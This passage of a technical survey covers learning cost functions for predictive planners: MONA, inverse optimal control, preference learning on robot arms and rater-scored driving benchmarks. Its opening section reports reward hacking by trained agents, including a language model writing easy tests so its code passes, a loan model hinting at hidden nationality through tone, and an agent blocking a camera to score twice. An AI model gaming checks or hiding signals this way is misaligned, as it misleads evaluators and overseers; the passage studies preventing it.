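The opposite approach keeps the optimiser short-sighted and relies on the rater to look ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In terms of costs, the agent chooses the action that minimises

cost of this step + rater's forecast of the action's effect on later costs

The rater makes the forecast without seeing what the action led to. In a version with a longer horizon, the agent minimises the costs of several steps plus a forecast at the end. This has the form of an MPC objective with a terminal cost, which here comes from a person's judgment of the future instead of from costs measured later.

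Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent an agent from learning a series of steps that earns a good score in a way its designers would reject. An early step in such a series often makes a later score unreliable. If no step gets credit for later scores, training gives the agent no reason to take that early step.

They tested this in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote test cases and then a program, which it had to run against its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning it wrote tests that were correct but too easy, and its programs did badly on better tests. With the short-sighted method its measured score was lower, but its programs were better.
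- **Reviewing loans.** A language model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. With the short-sighted method, nationality had no effect on its decisions.
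- **Pushing boxes.** An agent on a grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected the box. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push in both and score twice.

The box task is the most relevant to planners because Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon. With an exact forecast, a one-step agent pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. When the forecast had random errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but even with large errors some horizons gave good performance without blocking the camera. So a longer planning horizon can make behaviour worse if the cost function has a loophole. The forecasts came from a computed value function with added noise, so the test doesn't show how well people would forecast.

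The drawback is that the agent also fails to learn good strategies that the rater can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A delivery robot trained this way might never use a fast route through the basement if raters think it is a mistake. The three experiments don't measure this loss, because in each one the strategy the rater failed to anticipate was bad. The researchers don't recommend the method for today's AI systems, where they think monitoring for bad behaviour is usually enough.

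Their results also conflict with the advice to show raters simulated outcomes. In the loan task, they based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the job. The hints about nationality came back, because they helped the frozen copy make the decision that scored best. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer forecasts to hindsight, and would use other methods to deal with chatbots that flatter their raters. They were worried about an outcome score that the agent could exploit, whereas Liang and colleagues were worried that a chatbot could raise its rater's expectations. For a delivery robot, the choice depends on the outcome measure. Hindsight is probably safer if the measure is an arrival time confirmed by the recipient, which is hard to fake, but probably not if it is a door sensor that the robot can trigger without delivering anything.

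Forecasting also requires raters to know how skilled the machine is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) simulated raters who assumed that an agent would make random moves at a certain rate. Training generally worked best when the assumed rate was correct. When raters assumed too few random moves, the agent learned to walk close to cliffs and often fell off. People who overestimate how precisely a delivery robot steers could similarly approve a shortcut along the top of a staircase.

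### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | What the engineer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Longer clips | More rater time | The clip may still end too early |
| Short clips with the recorded outcome | Runs that continue after the clip | Luck or a later mistake may decide the outcome |
| Short clips with a simulated outcome | A simulator that is accurate over the whole task | Raters reward motion that exploits its errors |
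| Terminal cost computed from the learned stage cost | A stage cost without raters' forecasts in it, and a model of the task | Errors in the stage cost add up |
| Approval by a rater who forecasts | Raters who understand the task and the machine | The planner misses good plans that raters can't foresee |

If the stage cost already covers the consequence, a terminal cost is usually the best thing to try first. The delivery robot's stage cost increases with every second, so a computer with a map and a report of the blocked corridor can calculate the total delay without raters having to watch it. A learned terminal cost also helped in the lane-change example of Jain and colleagues. But if raters' answers already reflect the delay, adding a terminal cost counts it twice.

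Other consequences are harder to value in advance, such as office staff taking the stairs because the robot keeps blocking the lift. Raters have to find out about these before they can judge them. Recorded outcomes are preferable where the robot can safely make the trip, because they contain no simulator error. Several runs from the same state would help to average out luck. Simulated outcomes make more sense for collisions and falls, which are unsafe to produce with a real robot. The engineer should check the simulator most carefully on the plans that raters like best, since simulator errors are most likely to have made those plans look better than they are.

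## Inverse optimal control on robots and human movement

Someone who steers a robot arm through a whole task sees how it turns out, so a recording of the task reflects some of the foresight that short clips lack. Inverse optimal control infers cost functions from such recordings, and researchers have tried it on simulated robots, real robots and the human body. In simulation, they can compare the learned cost with the true one. A person's true cost is unknown, so the most convincing test is whether the learned cost predicts what the person does in a new situation.

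### Matching demonstrations a few steps at a time

Older methods for learning a cost from demonstrations generally plan the whole task again each time they adjust the cost, which takes too long for a robot with many joints or a car that steers by camera. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare short plans with short pieces of the demonstrations instead. Their stage cost is g(x) plus a quadratic charge on the controls, where g is a small neural network that assigns a charge to each state. The algorithm needs a simulator that it can reset to any state, and demonstrations that record states but not necessarily actions. At each step of the task it does the following:

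1. It samples random control sequences of K steps from the current state and simulates them.
2. It gives each sequence a weight that falls exponentially as its cost rises.
3. It adjusts g to lower the charge on states in the matching K steps of the demonstrations, and to raise the charge on states that the heavily weighted sequences visit.
4. It averages the sequences by weight, applies the first control, and starts again from the next state.

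Once the planner's trajectories resemble the demonstrations, the two adjustments to g cancel out and it stops changing.

The six simulated test tasks were a pendulum, a spacecraft landing, walking robots with one, two and four legs, and a racing car that steers by camera images. Trained controllers, not people, supplied the demonstrations. Without noise in the controls, the learned cost gave at least 86% of the demonstrator's true score on every task except racing, where the car drove too slowly and scored 40%. The strongest older method in the comparison, f-IRL, did about as well on four tasks but scored 76% on the landing and 9% on the race.

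Xu, Gao and Hsu then used the costs they had learned without noise to control the same robots with a lot of noise. The table gives all scores as a percentage of the demonstrator's score without noise. It leaves out the pendulum, whose scores are negative.

| Task | Learned cost, no noise | Same cost, high noise | f-IRL cost, high noise | Demonstrator, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 105% | 76% | 44% | 71% |
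| One-legged robot | 95% | 67% | 62% | 90% |
| Two-legged robot | 99% | 69% | 22% | 72% |
| Four-legged robot | 86% | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| Racing car | 40% | 12% | 0% | 31% |

The test changed the noise but not the task or the type of planner. The four-legged robot dropped from 86% to 15%, but the demonstrator managed only 4% with the same noise, so the drop does not show that the learned cost failed. Only the one-legged robot and the car did much worse than the demonstrator. Xu, Gao and Hsu acknowledge that matching short plans may tie the cost to the planner used to learn it.

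They also varied K on the one-legged robot, whose task lasts 1,000 steps and on which the demonstrator scored 3,222. With K = 5 the robot improved quickly but stopped improving at a score of about 1,100. With K = 20 it reached 3,072 and passed 3,000 in less than a million simulated steps. With K = 100 it reached 3,083 but took over ten million steps to pass 3,000. Looking further ahead therefore helped a great deal between K = 5 and K = 20, but going on to K = 100 mostly added computation.

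K sets the length of both the plans and the demonstrated pieces, so the test can't show why K = 5 failed. The learned cost may have been wrong, or five steps may be too few to plan a hop under any cost of this form. Giving the cost learned at K = 20 to a five-step planner would help separate the two explanations.

The success at K = 20 contrasts with Bakshi and Bose's hopping robot, which often fell over when its planner searched hard on the true reward over 20 steps. The planners differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the demonstrator could stay upright for the whole run, and fitting g to its behaviour may have given the state cost some information about how to stay upright beyond 20 steps.

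Xu, Gao and Hsu also prove that small mismatches in the short plans add up slowly. If the planned and demonstrated control sequences differ by less than ε at every step (measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), then over a task of T steps

difference between the states visited < T × √(ε/2)

where the difference lies between 0 and 1. The error grows in proportion to T, while the error from simply copying actions can grow with T². But for a task of 1,000 steps the bound is below 1 only if ε is under 0.000002, so it gives little assurance about any particular robot.

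### Learning from part of a movement

Sometimes a recording covers only part of a task, for instance because a camera lost sight of the arm. *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) derives when a fragment is enough to recover the cost weights. It assumes that the stage cost is a weighted sum of r known features and that the dynamics are known, with n state coordinates and m inputs.

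If the movement is optimal, no small change to an action lowers the total cost. This condition gives m equations for each recorded step. The part of the task after the recording affects these equations only through n unknown numbers, λ, which measure how quickly the later cost changes with each coordinate of the state. They are the slope of the cost-to-go, so they play a role similar to that of a terminal cost. The method solves for λ and the feature weights together:

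H × (weights, λ) = 0

H is the recovery matrix. It has r + n columns, and m rows for each recorded step. Its rank, the number of independent equations it contains, shows whether the recording is sufficient:

| Rank of H | What it means |
|---|---|
| Below r + n − 1 | Several solutions fit, so the engineer may need more data or fewer overlapping features |
| r + n − 1 | If the list includes all the relevant features, the weights are correct up to scale |
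| r + n | No cost made from these features fits |

The corridor robot gives a small example. Its next distance from the centre is x + u, and the two features are x² and u². Suppose it starts at a distance of 8 and moves by −4, −2 and −1, reaching 4, 2 and 1. Eliminating λ from the equations for two successive moves leaves

weight on distance / weight on effort = (later move − earlier move) / distance after the earlier move

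The first two moves give a ratio of (−2 + 4)/4 = 0.5, and the last two give (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5. The equations agree, so the rank is 2, which equals r + n − 1. If the last move had been −1.5, the second ratio would have been 0.25. The rank would then be 3, and no pair of weights could explain all three moves.

Leaving out λ can give badly wrong weights. Jin, Kulić and colleagues compared their method, which includes λ, with older ones that leave it out, on a simulated linear system that ran for 100 steps. The older methods needed about 25 steps of data to recover the weights if the recording started at step 1, and 60 if it started at step 3. From three later starting points, they converged to wrong weights, one of them negative, until the recording reached the end of the task. The method with λ needed about 20 steps from any of the starting points.

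The main test used a simulated two-link arm that moves between two poses in one second, recorded in 2,000 steps. The arm's true cost weights the squared torque at one joint by 0.6 and at the other by 0.4. Three steps are enough in principle to find these weights, but the method needed 65 on average with the least measurement noise and 289 with the most, because steps half a millisecond apart are almost identical. The recovered weights were within about 0.2% of the true ones. At the middle noise level, adding four irrelevant features raised the number of steps from 101 to 414 and the error from 0.17% to 0.32%.

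This is very accurate, but the simulated arm met every assumption of the method. The test also checked only the weights and did not use them to plan a different movement.

### Recordings of a planner that keeps replanning

The rank test assumes that the recording comes from a single optimal trajectory. The corridor planner with a two-step horizon and equal weights on distance and effort produces the same recording. The recovery matrix therefore passes the test but gives distance a weight of 0.5 instead of the true weight of 1.

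Comparing short plans with pieces of the recording leads to the opposite error. From a distance of 8, the two-step planner plans one move and then no move, because its horizon ends before a second move could bring any benefit. In the recording, the next distances are 4 and then 2. Such a plan comes closest to these by moving to 3 and staying there, which requires a weight of 1.67.

| How the engineer interprets the recording | Fitted weight on distance | Path of a two-step planner with this weight |
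|---|---|---|
| Part of one long optimal trajectory | 0.5 | 8, 5.3, 3.6 |
| Two-step plans carried out in full | 1.67 | 8, 3, 1.1 |
| First moves of successive plans | 1 | 8, 4, 2 |

*Inverse Model Predictive Control* (2024) takes the last approach and looks for the cost whose closed loop comes closest to the demonstration. This makes the fitting harder. If a weight changes, so does the robot's first action, which leads to a different next state and therefore a different next plan. By the chain rule, the effect of a weight θ builds up from step to step:

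effect on next state = ∂f/∂x × effect on state + ∂f/∂u × (∂u/∂θ + ∂u/∂x × effect on state)

The method was tried in five simulations and on two tasks with real mobile robots. In tests that included a real quadrotor, fitting the closed loop also worked better than fitting single plans.

Han, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, learn a cost from demonstrations that do not include actions. An MPC planner acts on the cost while it is still being learned, whereas the usual approach is to learn the cost with a separate algorithm and give it to the planner afterwards. A learned value function accounts for what lies beyond the planning horizon. They used the method for simulated control tasks and for navigation with a real robot, where a few demonstrations, or even one, were enough.

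The demonstrator can also be a better planner. *ZipMPC* (2025) uses a neural network to choose cost parameters for a short-horizon planner so that its plans match those of a long-horizon planner, which behaves well but is too slow to run on the robot. It achieved the long-term objective better than automatic tuning of the cost parameters did. In *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), a network with memory corrects hand-set parameters, and the teacher has perfect knowledge of the situation.

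Both methods compare predicted trajectories, so the error in the corridor example could affect them too. *VIGOR-MPC* allows the comparison to cover fewer steps than the short plan. In the corridor example, comparing only the first step would give the correct weight of 1, because the robot carries out only that step.

The resulting costs are substitutes, like the one in Jain, Chan and colleagues' lane-change example, and the long-horizon planner still needs its own cost, which could come from comparisons. An engineer could fit a stage cost to raters' answers, check how the long-horizon planner behaves with it, and then train the short-horizon planner to imitate the long-horizon one. This would keep the description of people's preferences separate from the adjustments for a short horizon.

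### Human movement

When the demonstrator is a person, there are no true weights to compare the learned weights with, and the person may not be minimising any fixed cost. Researchers can still check whether a learned cost predicts movements left out of the fit. Repeats of the same movement are a weak test because many different costs can produce that movement, so it is better to test with a new target or a heavier load. Researchers can also generate artificial movements from a known cost, using the same body model, and see whether the method recovers that cost. This tests the method, but not whether people move as the model does.

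Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2019), in *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, train a predictive model of how people move an object. They assume an infinite planning horizon and learn both the cost of the movement and the limits on it. Learning the limits matters because a person may keep an elbow low either to save effort or because the shoulder can't go any further. Without limits in the model, the low elbow can only be explained by a cost, which would then also apply to movements that never come near the limit.

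Menner and colleagues' method can learn from short, selected segments because any part of an optimal path is itself optimal between its endpoints. According to *Inverse Optimal Control for Dynamic Systems with Inequality Constraints* (2023), the method calculates the cost of the movement after each segment and includes it in the fit. Jin, Kulić and colleagues instead leave this later cost unknown and solve for its slope. Menner and colleagues' method needs less computation during the fit, but it requires processing the whole movement beforehand, which makes it hard to use while the person is still moving.

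*Minimal Observations Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Predicting Human Box-Lifting Motions* reports an average error of 11.5 degrees across all joint angles for lifting a box onto a table, less than comparable methods. That is still a large error for a robot working nearby, because 11.5 degrees at the shoulder alone would move the hand of a straight 60-centimetre arm by about 12 centimetres. The researchers chose the method's settings with a grid search, so the error could be higher for people or boxes not included in the search.

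The fitted weights changed during the lift. At first they mainly penalised torque in the legs, then fast changes in the movement of the joints and the speed of the box, and finally closeness to the table. People may shift their priorities in this way, but someone with constant priorities who plans only half a second ahead would also start avoiding the table late, when it comes within the planning horizon. Changing weights are also hard to reuse, because they don't determine when a planner should switch from one set to the next if the table is higher.

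*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) prefers weighted sums of known features to neural networks because standard MPC solvers can handle them and people can interpret the weights. The interpretation still depends on the body model, because an inferred cost inherits the model's simplifying assumptions (*A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, 2021). For example, if the model leaves out the energy that tendons store and return, a springy gait looks wasteful, and the fit may suggest that walkers care little about effort.

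Some experiments are designed so that people's choices reveal more about what they are trying to minimise. In one widely used dataset, 15 seated people pointed at a vertical bar instead of a single point, so they could choose which height to reach for.

Seated balance experiments can also check whether inferred cost weights are repeatable. People sit on a robotic seat with their eyes open, closed, or closed while a device vibrates their lower-back muscles. The measurements are consistent within and between visits, and inverse MPC can infer from them what a person is trying to control. If a patient's inferred weights differ between visits although the measurements hardly change, the weights are too uncertain to guide treatment. Stable weights could still be wrong, since a mistaken body model would distort them the same way each time.

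People also replan when someone else is in the way. When two people assemble parts side by side, a model that keeps replanning with a learned cost can predict their reaching movements better than simpler models. Repeated replanning is closer to how an MPC planner works than planning a single optimal movement. The shared task also tests the learned cost in a setting where a partner's movements keep changing.

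### Comparisons and corrections on real robots

People often find it hard to demonstrate a good movement with a seven-joint robot arm, but they can usually improve a bad one. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that learned from such improvements on two robots. Baxter moved groceries at a checkout, and PR2 did household tasks. The robot ranked several trajectories by its current estimate of the user's preferences. The user could then pick a better trajectory than the top one on a touch screen, or correct a single point of the top one, which on Baxter meant moving the arm by hand. Either way, the robot received a comparison between the trajectory it had proposed and a better one.

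In terms of costs, each correction changes the feature weights by a simple rule:

new weights = old weights + features of the proposed trajectory − features of the corrected one

Suppose Baxter is moving a knife, and a user's correction reduces the feature for closeness to a person from 5 to 1 but increases the path length from 10 to 12. The weight on closeness correctly rises by 4, but the weight on path length also falls by 2, even though the user only tolerated the longer path. Corrections on other tasks have to reverse such side effects.

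The researchers prove that the average shortfall from the user's best trajectory shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T corrections, as long as the corrections improve the trajectory on average. Experts rated 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5. The table gives the rating of the robot's top choice as a share of the best available rating, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Baxter, groceries | PR2, household |
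|---|---|---|
| Preferences written by hand | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Corrections treated as perfect demonstrations | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Corrections treated as improvements | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The last two methods use the same kind of feedback in different ways. When a user moves the arm slightly away from a vase, the corrected trajectory may still be far from ideal. Treating it as ideal produces contradictory examples, while treating it as a comparison requires only that it be better than the original.

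The robots also started with better rankings on new tasks if they had trained on similar ones. This helped less when both the object and the surroundings changed than when only one did. In a small user study, five students trained Baxter and two trained PR2, each on ten tasks. On average they needed three selections and two corrected points per task, and training Baxter took about five and a half minutes per task. The Baxter users rated their own results 3.8 out of 5 on average and each other's 3.6. These results are for complete trajectories, so they do not show how the learned weights would work in a short-horizon planner.

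Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, tested demonstrations alone against a mix of demonstrations and comparisons. Fifteen people each taught a Fetch robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a box, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The cost had three features: distance to the goal, height above the table and distance to the box. The researchers trained a policy on each learned cost in simulation and ran it on the real arm in a changed scene.

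Participants significantly preferred the robot that had learned from comparisons. The other robot, after learning from five demonstrations, often did not try to reach the goal. In several cases the fit had put too much weight on avoiding the box. This did little harm in the training scene, but in one test scene the box was closer to the robot, and avoiding it outweighed reaching the goal. Here the comparisons added information about how to trade one feature against another, which a few demonstrations in a single scene had left uncertain.

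The comparisons did not make teaching noticeably easier. Participants gave the two methods similar ratings for ease of use, and they had to wait about 45 seconds for each new pair of trajectories, or more than 11 minutes in all. The study also doesn't show whether 15 comparisons would work better than spending the same time on demonstrations in several scenes.

In simulations with computer-generated answers, matching the accuracy of one demonstration plus 10 comparisons took 30 comparisons without a demonstration for a driving task, 35 for a spacecraft landing and 20 for the Fetch arm. On the Fetch task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, probably because good demonstrations were harder to produce there and the extra ones skewed the estimate.

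Bıyık and colleagues also tested how to choose the questions. They compute

value of a question = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

If two trajectories are identical, the answer is random whether or not the weights are known, so it gives no information. If half of the plausible weights clearly favour one trajectory and half clearly favour the other, the answer gives almost one bit of information. This deals with the problem that El Hasnaouy and colleagues solved by adding a term for the distance between clips. In user studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on the real Fetch arm, participants found these questions significantly easier than those from an older method, under which a pair of identical trajectories could count as ideal.

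### When no available cost explains a correction

All of these methods need a list of features, and the list may be incomplete. Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee over a laptop, and its cost function includes only path length and height above the table. A user pushes the arm sideways, around the laptop. The path gets longer and the height stays the same, so the update rule lowers the weight on path length. The robot then takes detours everywhere and still carries coffee over laptops.

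The noise in a model of the user can reveal this problem. Bıyık and colleagues assume that the probability of a demonstration falls exponentially with β times its cost, where β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the cost. The same idea applies to a correction:

P(corrected trajectory preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (cost of corrected − cost of proposed)))

If some permitted weights give the corrected trajectory a lower cost, a large β fits the correction well. In the coffee example, any positive weight on path length raises the corrected trajectory's cost, so the best fit is β = 0, which treats the push as a random choice. The robot can then keep its weights unchanged and ask for an explanation or a new feature.

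A single push isn't enough to tell whether the cost function is missing a feature or the user pushed clumsily. Over many corrections, clumsy errors should go in different directions, while a missing feature leaves a pattern, such as repeated pushes away from laptops.

For complete movements, the recovery matrix can similarly show when no cost made from the listed features fits, because its rank then reaches r + n. Noise in real data also raises the rank, so Jin, Kulić and colleagues compare the matrix's two smallest singular values. A singular value close to zero means the equations nearly have a solution. If only the smallest is close to zero, one set of weights fits clearly better than the others. If neither is, the features probably can't explain the movement, or the measurements are too noisy to tell.

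Adding every feature an engineer can think of is only a partial remedy. In the two-link arm test, four unnecessary features quadrupled the data needed. If two features overlap so that different weights explain the same movement, the rank stays below r + n − 1 however long the recording is.

Some machines may be better tuned without features. In *A Sample-Efficient Black-Box Optimizer...*, Thatte, Duan and Geyer (2017) tuned a robotic leg prosthesis by having the user walk with two sets of control parameters and choose the better one. The user can judge comfort and a sense of stability, which are hard to measure. The algorithm needs about five seconds to choose the next pair, and in a pilot study it found good settings more consistently than two other search methods. As with Zhu and colleagues' tuning of MPC, the user's choices don't produce a cost function that another controller could use,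 so a new control design would require new walking comparisons.

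## Driving planners judged by passengers and raters

Driving has the same problem as the delivery robot, but at higher speed. The planner looks a few seconds ahead, and a poor choice of lane may do no harm until the car misses its exit a minute later. People judge the ride, but how much of it they see varies a lot. A passenger can compare whole rides, while a rater at a screen may score only a few seconds of planned motion.

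### Tuning a planner by comparing laps

*Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) uses a passenger's comparisons to set the weights of an MPC planner. The stage cost is travel time plus five weighted comfort terms: the squares of forward acceleration, braking, sideways acceleration, and forward and sideways jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). Hard limits keep the car on the road and within its tyres' grip whatever the weights are. Preferential Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how much the passenger likes each combination of weights, and uses it to choose the next two combinations to compare.

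With more than three weights, the ordinary method needed an impractical number of test drives, some of them unpleasant for the passenger. The researchers therefore started it with comparisons based on human driving. Skilled drivers drove 22 laps of a 2.4-kilometre test track in five styles, with instructions to drive either comfortably or quickly. The researchers built a model of human driving from four of the styles, simulated 3,125 combinations of weights, and scored each by how well its lap fitted the model. They gave the optimiser the 243 pairs with the largest differences in score, out of almost 4.9 million possible pairs, and set it to treat these comparisons as less reliable than the passenger's own answers.

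The passenger was also simulated, and preferred whichever lap was more like the fifth style. In the run that the paper shows in detail, the ordinary method needed about 60 comparisons to reach the quality that the method with the head start reached at its first comparison. Each comparison takes two laps, so the head start saved about 118 laps, or 283 kilometres of driving. It was also consistently better over five runs of each method. GLISp, the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues used to tune MPC, did about as well as the ordinary method. However, the simulated laps seem to come from one plan covering the whole track, so they don't show how the weights would work in a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead.

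The saving also depends on passengers wanting roughly what drivers choose for themselves. This was built into the simulation, where the passenger preferred whatever resembled a human driver. A real passenger may not see a bend coming and may want a gentler ride through it than they would choose when driving. Researchers could test this by recording people's own driving and having them compare it, as passengers, with gentler versions without knowing which is which. If people chose the gentler ride, the recorded laps would still help to rule out extreme settings, but the search would start from a ride less gentle than passengers want.

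### Cost maps from driving data

Unlike comfort weights, a cost map indicates where a car should drive. It assigns a cost to each patch of ground around the vehicle, and the planner adds up these costs along a path. *Watch This* (2016) learned such maps from more than 25,000 trajectories that people drove in pedestrian areas of Milton Keynes. The learned maps had advantages over a carefully hand-designed one and worked despite errors in sensor calibration.

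In *Approximate Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Vision-based Imitation Learning*, Lee, Vlahov and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to imitate driving, extracted a cost map from it, and gave the map to an MPC planner. Their method outperformed other ways of generating cost maps in unfamiliar surroundings. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) learned costs that account for their network's uncertainty. Their method reproduced expert paths 44% better and needed 57% fewer human interventions than a baseline that used only the shape of the terrain. The intervention figure is more useful because it comes from a vehicle acting on its own plans.

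Traffic complicates this because a patch of road that a lorry occupies now may be free in two seconds. A spatiotemporal cost map therefore gives each place a separate cost for each moment of the plan. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) learns costs over the futures that a car can reach. It cites work by Lee, Isele, Theodorou and Bae on inferring spatiotemporal cost maps for MPC from demonstrations.

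A learned cost map can also partly make up for a planner's short horizon. If expert drivers change lanes well before an exit, the map may assign a higher cost to the lane farther from the exit long before the exit comes within the planning horizon. But it would then also push cars that aren't exiting into the exit lane, unless its costs depend on the route.

### Rating five seconds of driving

Many newer planners are end-to-end, meaning that a neural network turns camera images directly into a planned path, often without an explicit cost function. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,021 recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo for testing these planners. Each covers 20 seconds around a rare event, such as debris on the road or a pedestrian doing something unexpected. For each of the 479 validation recordings, trained raters scored three possible trajectories for the five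 seconds after the critical moment.

A motion-prediction model proposed up to 64 trajectories, and software narrowed them to a varied set of usually fewer than 12. The rater picked three, at least one of them good, and started each at 10 points. Raters deducted two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They could deduct more if a trajectory had several faults. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that such labels depend on the instructions, and these instructions partly fix the trade-off between kinds of fault in advance. For example, before any extra deduction, a plan that brakes unnecessarily and then drives too slowly loses as many points as one with a near miss.

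The rater feedback score measures how close a new plan comes to the rated trajectories after three and five seconds:

score = rating × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

Here r is the plan's forward or sideways error divided by the error allowed in that direction, whichever ratio is larger. At speeds above 11 metres per second, the allowance is 4 metres forwards or backwards and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five seconds. The best score over the three trajectories counts. The final score is the average over the two moments, but never less than 4.

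Suppose a plan is within the allowance of a trajectory rated 10 after three seconds but 9 metres behind it after five. At five seconds r is 1.25 and the plan scores 5.6, so its overall score averages 7.8. A smooth plan and a jerky one get the same score if they pass through the same points at those two times. Because the minimum score is 4, a plan far from all three trajectories gets 4 whether it is merely unusual or heads for a pedestrian.

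The raters could move through the whole 20-second scene, not just five seconds of it, and check each trajectory against what other road users did next. But those road users were reacting to the car in the recording, which may have braked where the rated trajectory speeds up.

Across 19 planners, the score agreed only mildly with the usual measure, the average distance from one reference path. One planner was among the best on distance but scored well below most others on the raters' labels. This supports using ratings, since several paths can be good, but it doesn't show that a higher score means better driving. Xu and colleagues did not let the planners drive, a limitation they acknowledge, because simulating realistic camera images takes too many resources.

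### Training planners on the ratings

A score used to compare planners can also be used to train them. *Poutine* (2025) used the rater feedback score as the reward in reinforcement learning, and its score on the hidden test rose from 7.91 to 7.99. *DriveMA* (2026) did the same with the 479 rated scenes. Its best version scored 8.079, the highest of the earlier published results compared in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026).

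Seo and Joa reached 8.135 with Alpamayo 1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They left the model unchanged and trained a small controller to decide how strongly the reasoning should influence the path. On 358 rated scenes held out from training, the controller raised the score from 8.24 to 8.30.

In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of using judgments of trajectories. They took a planner trained to imitate driving and trained it further with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred trajectory of a pair more likely relative to the rejected one without fitting a separate cost function. People judged some of the pairs, and the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the others.

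| Further training | Rater feedback score | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| AI-judged pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitating the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation plus human-judged pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation plus AI-judged pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Almost two thirds of the total gain came from imitating the top-rated trajectory. The AI-judged pairs then raised the score more than the human-judged pairs did, but each scene had 11 AI-judged pairs and only three human-judged ones, so this doesn't show that the AI is the better judge. When the AI just picked one of the original planner's trajectories, its choices scored 7.30, compared with 7.23 for the trajectories the planner gave the highest probability.

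Some learned rewards don't come from people. The IRL-VLA planner, for example, learns from a reward model fitted to the output of a scoring formula, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Even when people do rate the trajectories, a planner with a higher score may not drive better on the road. Xu and colleagues did not test their planners in closed loop in *VL-DPO*. Seo and Joa ran closed-loop tests, but with a controller trained on distance from recorded paths instead of ratings.

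### Why good plans can lead to bad driving

An open-loop test compares a plan with a recording of a human driver but never executes the plan, so the car always follows the recorded path. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the car, so each error changes the planner's next inputs.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The benchmark's open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second forecast matches the human driver, and its closed-loop score covers factors such as collisions, progress and comfort in a 15-second simulation. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

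| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the lane centre by a simple rule | 38 | 77 |
| Urban Driver, a learned planner | 82 | 50 |
| PDM-Open, learned from the lane centre and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, simulates 15 candidate plans and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, PDM-Closed with a learned forecast after two seconds | 84 | 92 |

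PDM-Open had the best forecasts even though it received no information about other road users. In one closed-loop example, its small errors accumulated until it left the road. PDM-Closed works much like MPC, and it had an advantage because its scoring formula closely resembled the benchmark's. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out that the simple rule also controlled the other cars, which may have favoured planners built on that rule.

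The hybrid changed only the part of each plan after the first two seconds, which the simulator's steering and speed control did not use. This doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove. When Dauner and colleagues applied the learned correction from the start of the plan, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58. Raters can likewise judge a five-second plan partly on seconds that the car will never drive, because it replans first.

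Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, traced how the errors grow by testing planners on 269 turns in three simulators that reconstruct real streets. In an open-loop test, four planners' plans succeeded on 86–95% of turns. When the planners drove, they passed only 9–68%, even under a more lenient rule. Without Seo and Joa's controller, Alpamayo 1.5, the model behind the record rater score, passed 66%, 28% and 42% of turns in the three simulators.

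Inside junctions, one planner's path was more than a metre from the human path two seconds ahead in 2–3% of frames when the car was where the human had been, and in 12% when the planner drove. Turning the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction made three planners fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotating it by the same angle in a random direction fixed three. Small heading errors therefore caused many of these failures, although a rater would hardly notice them in a single plan.

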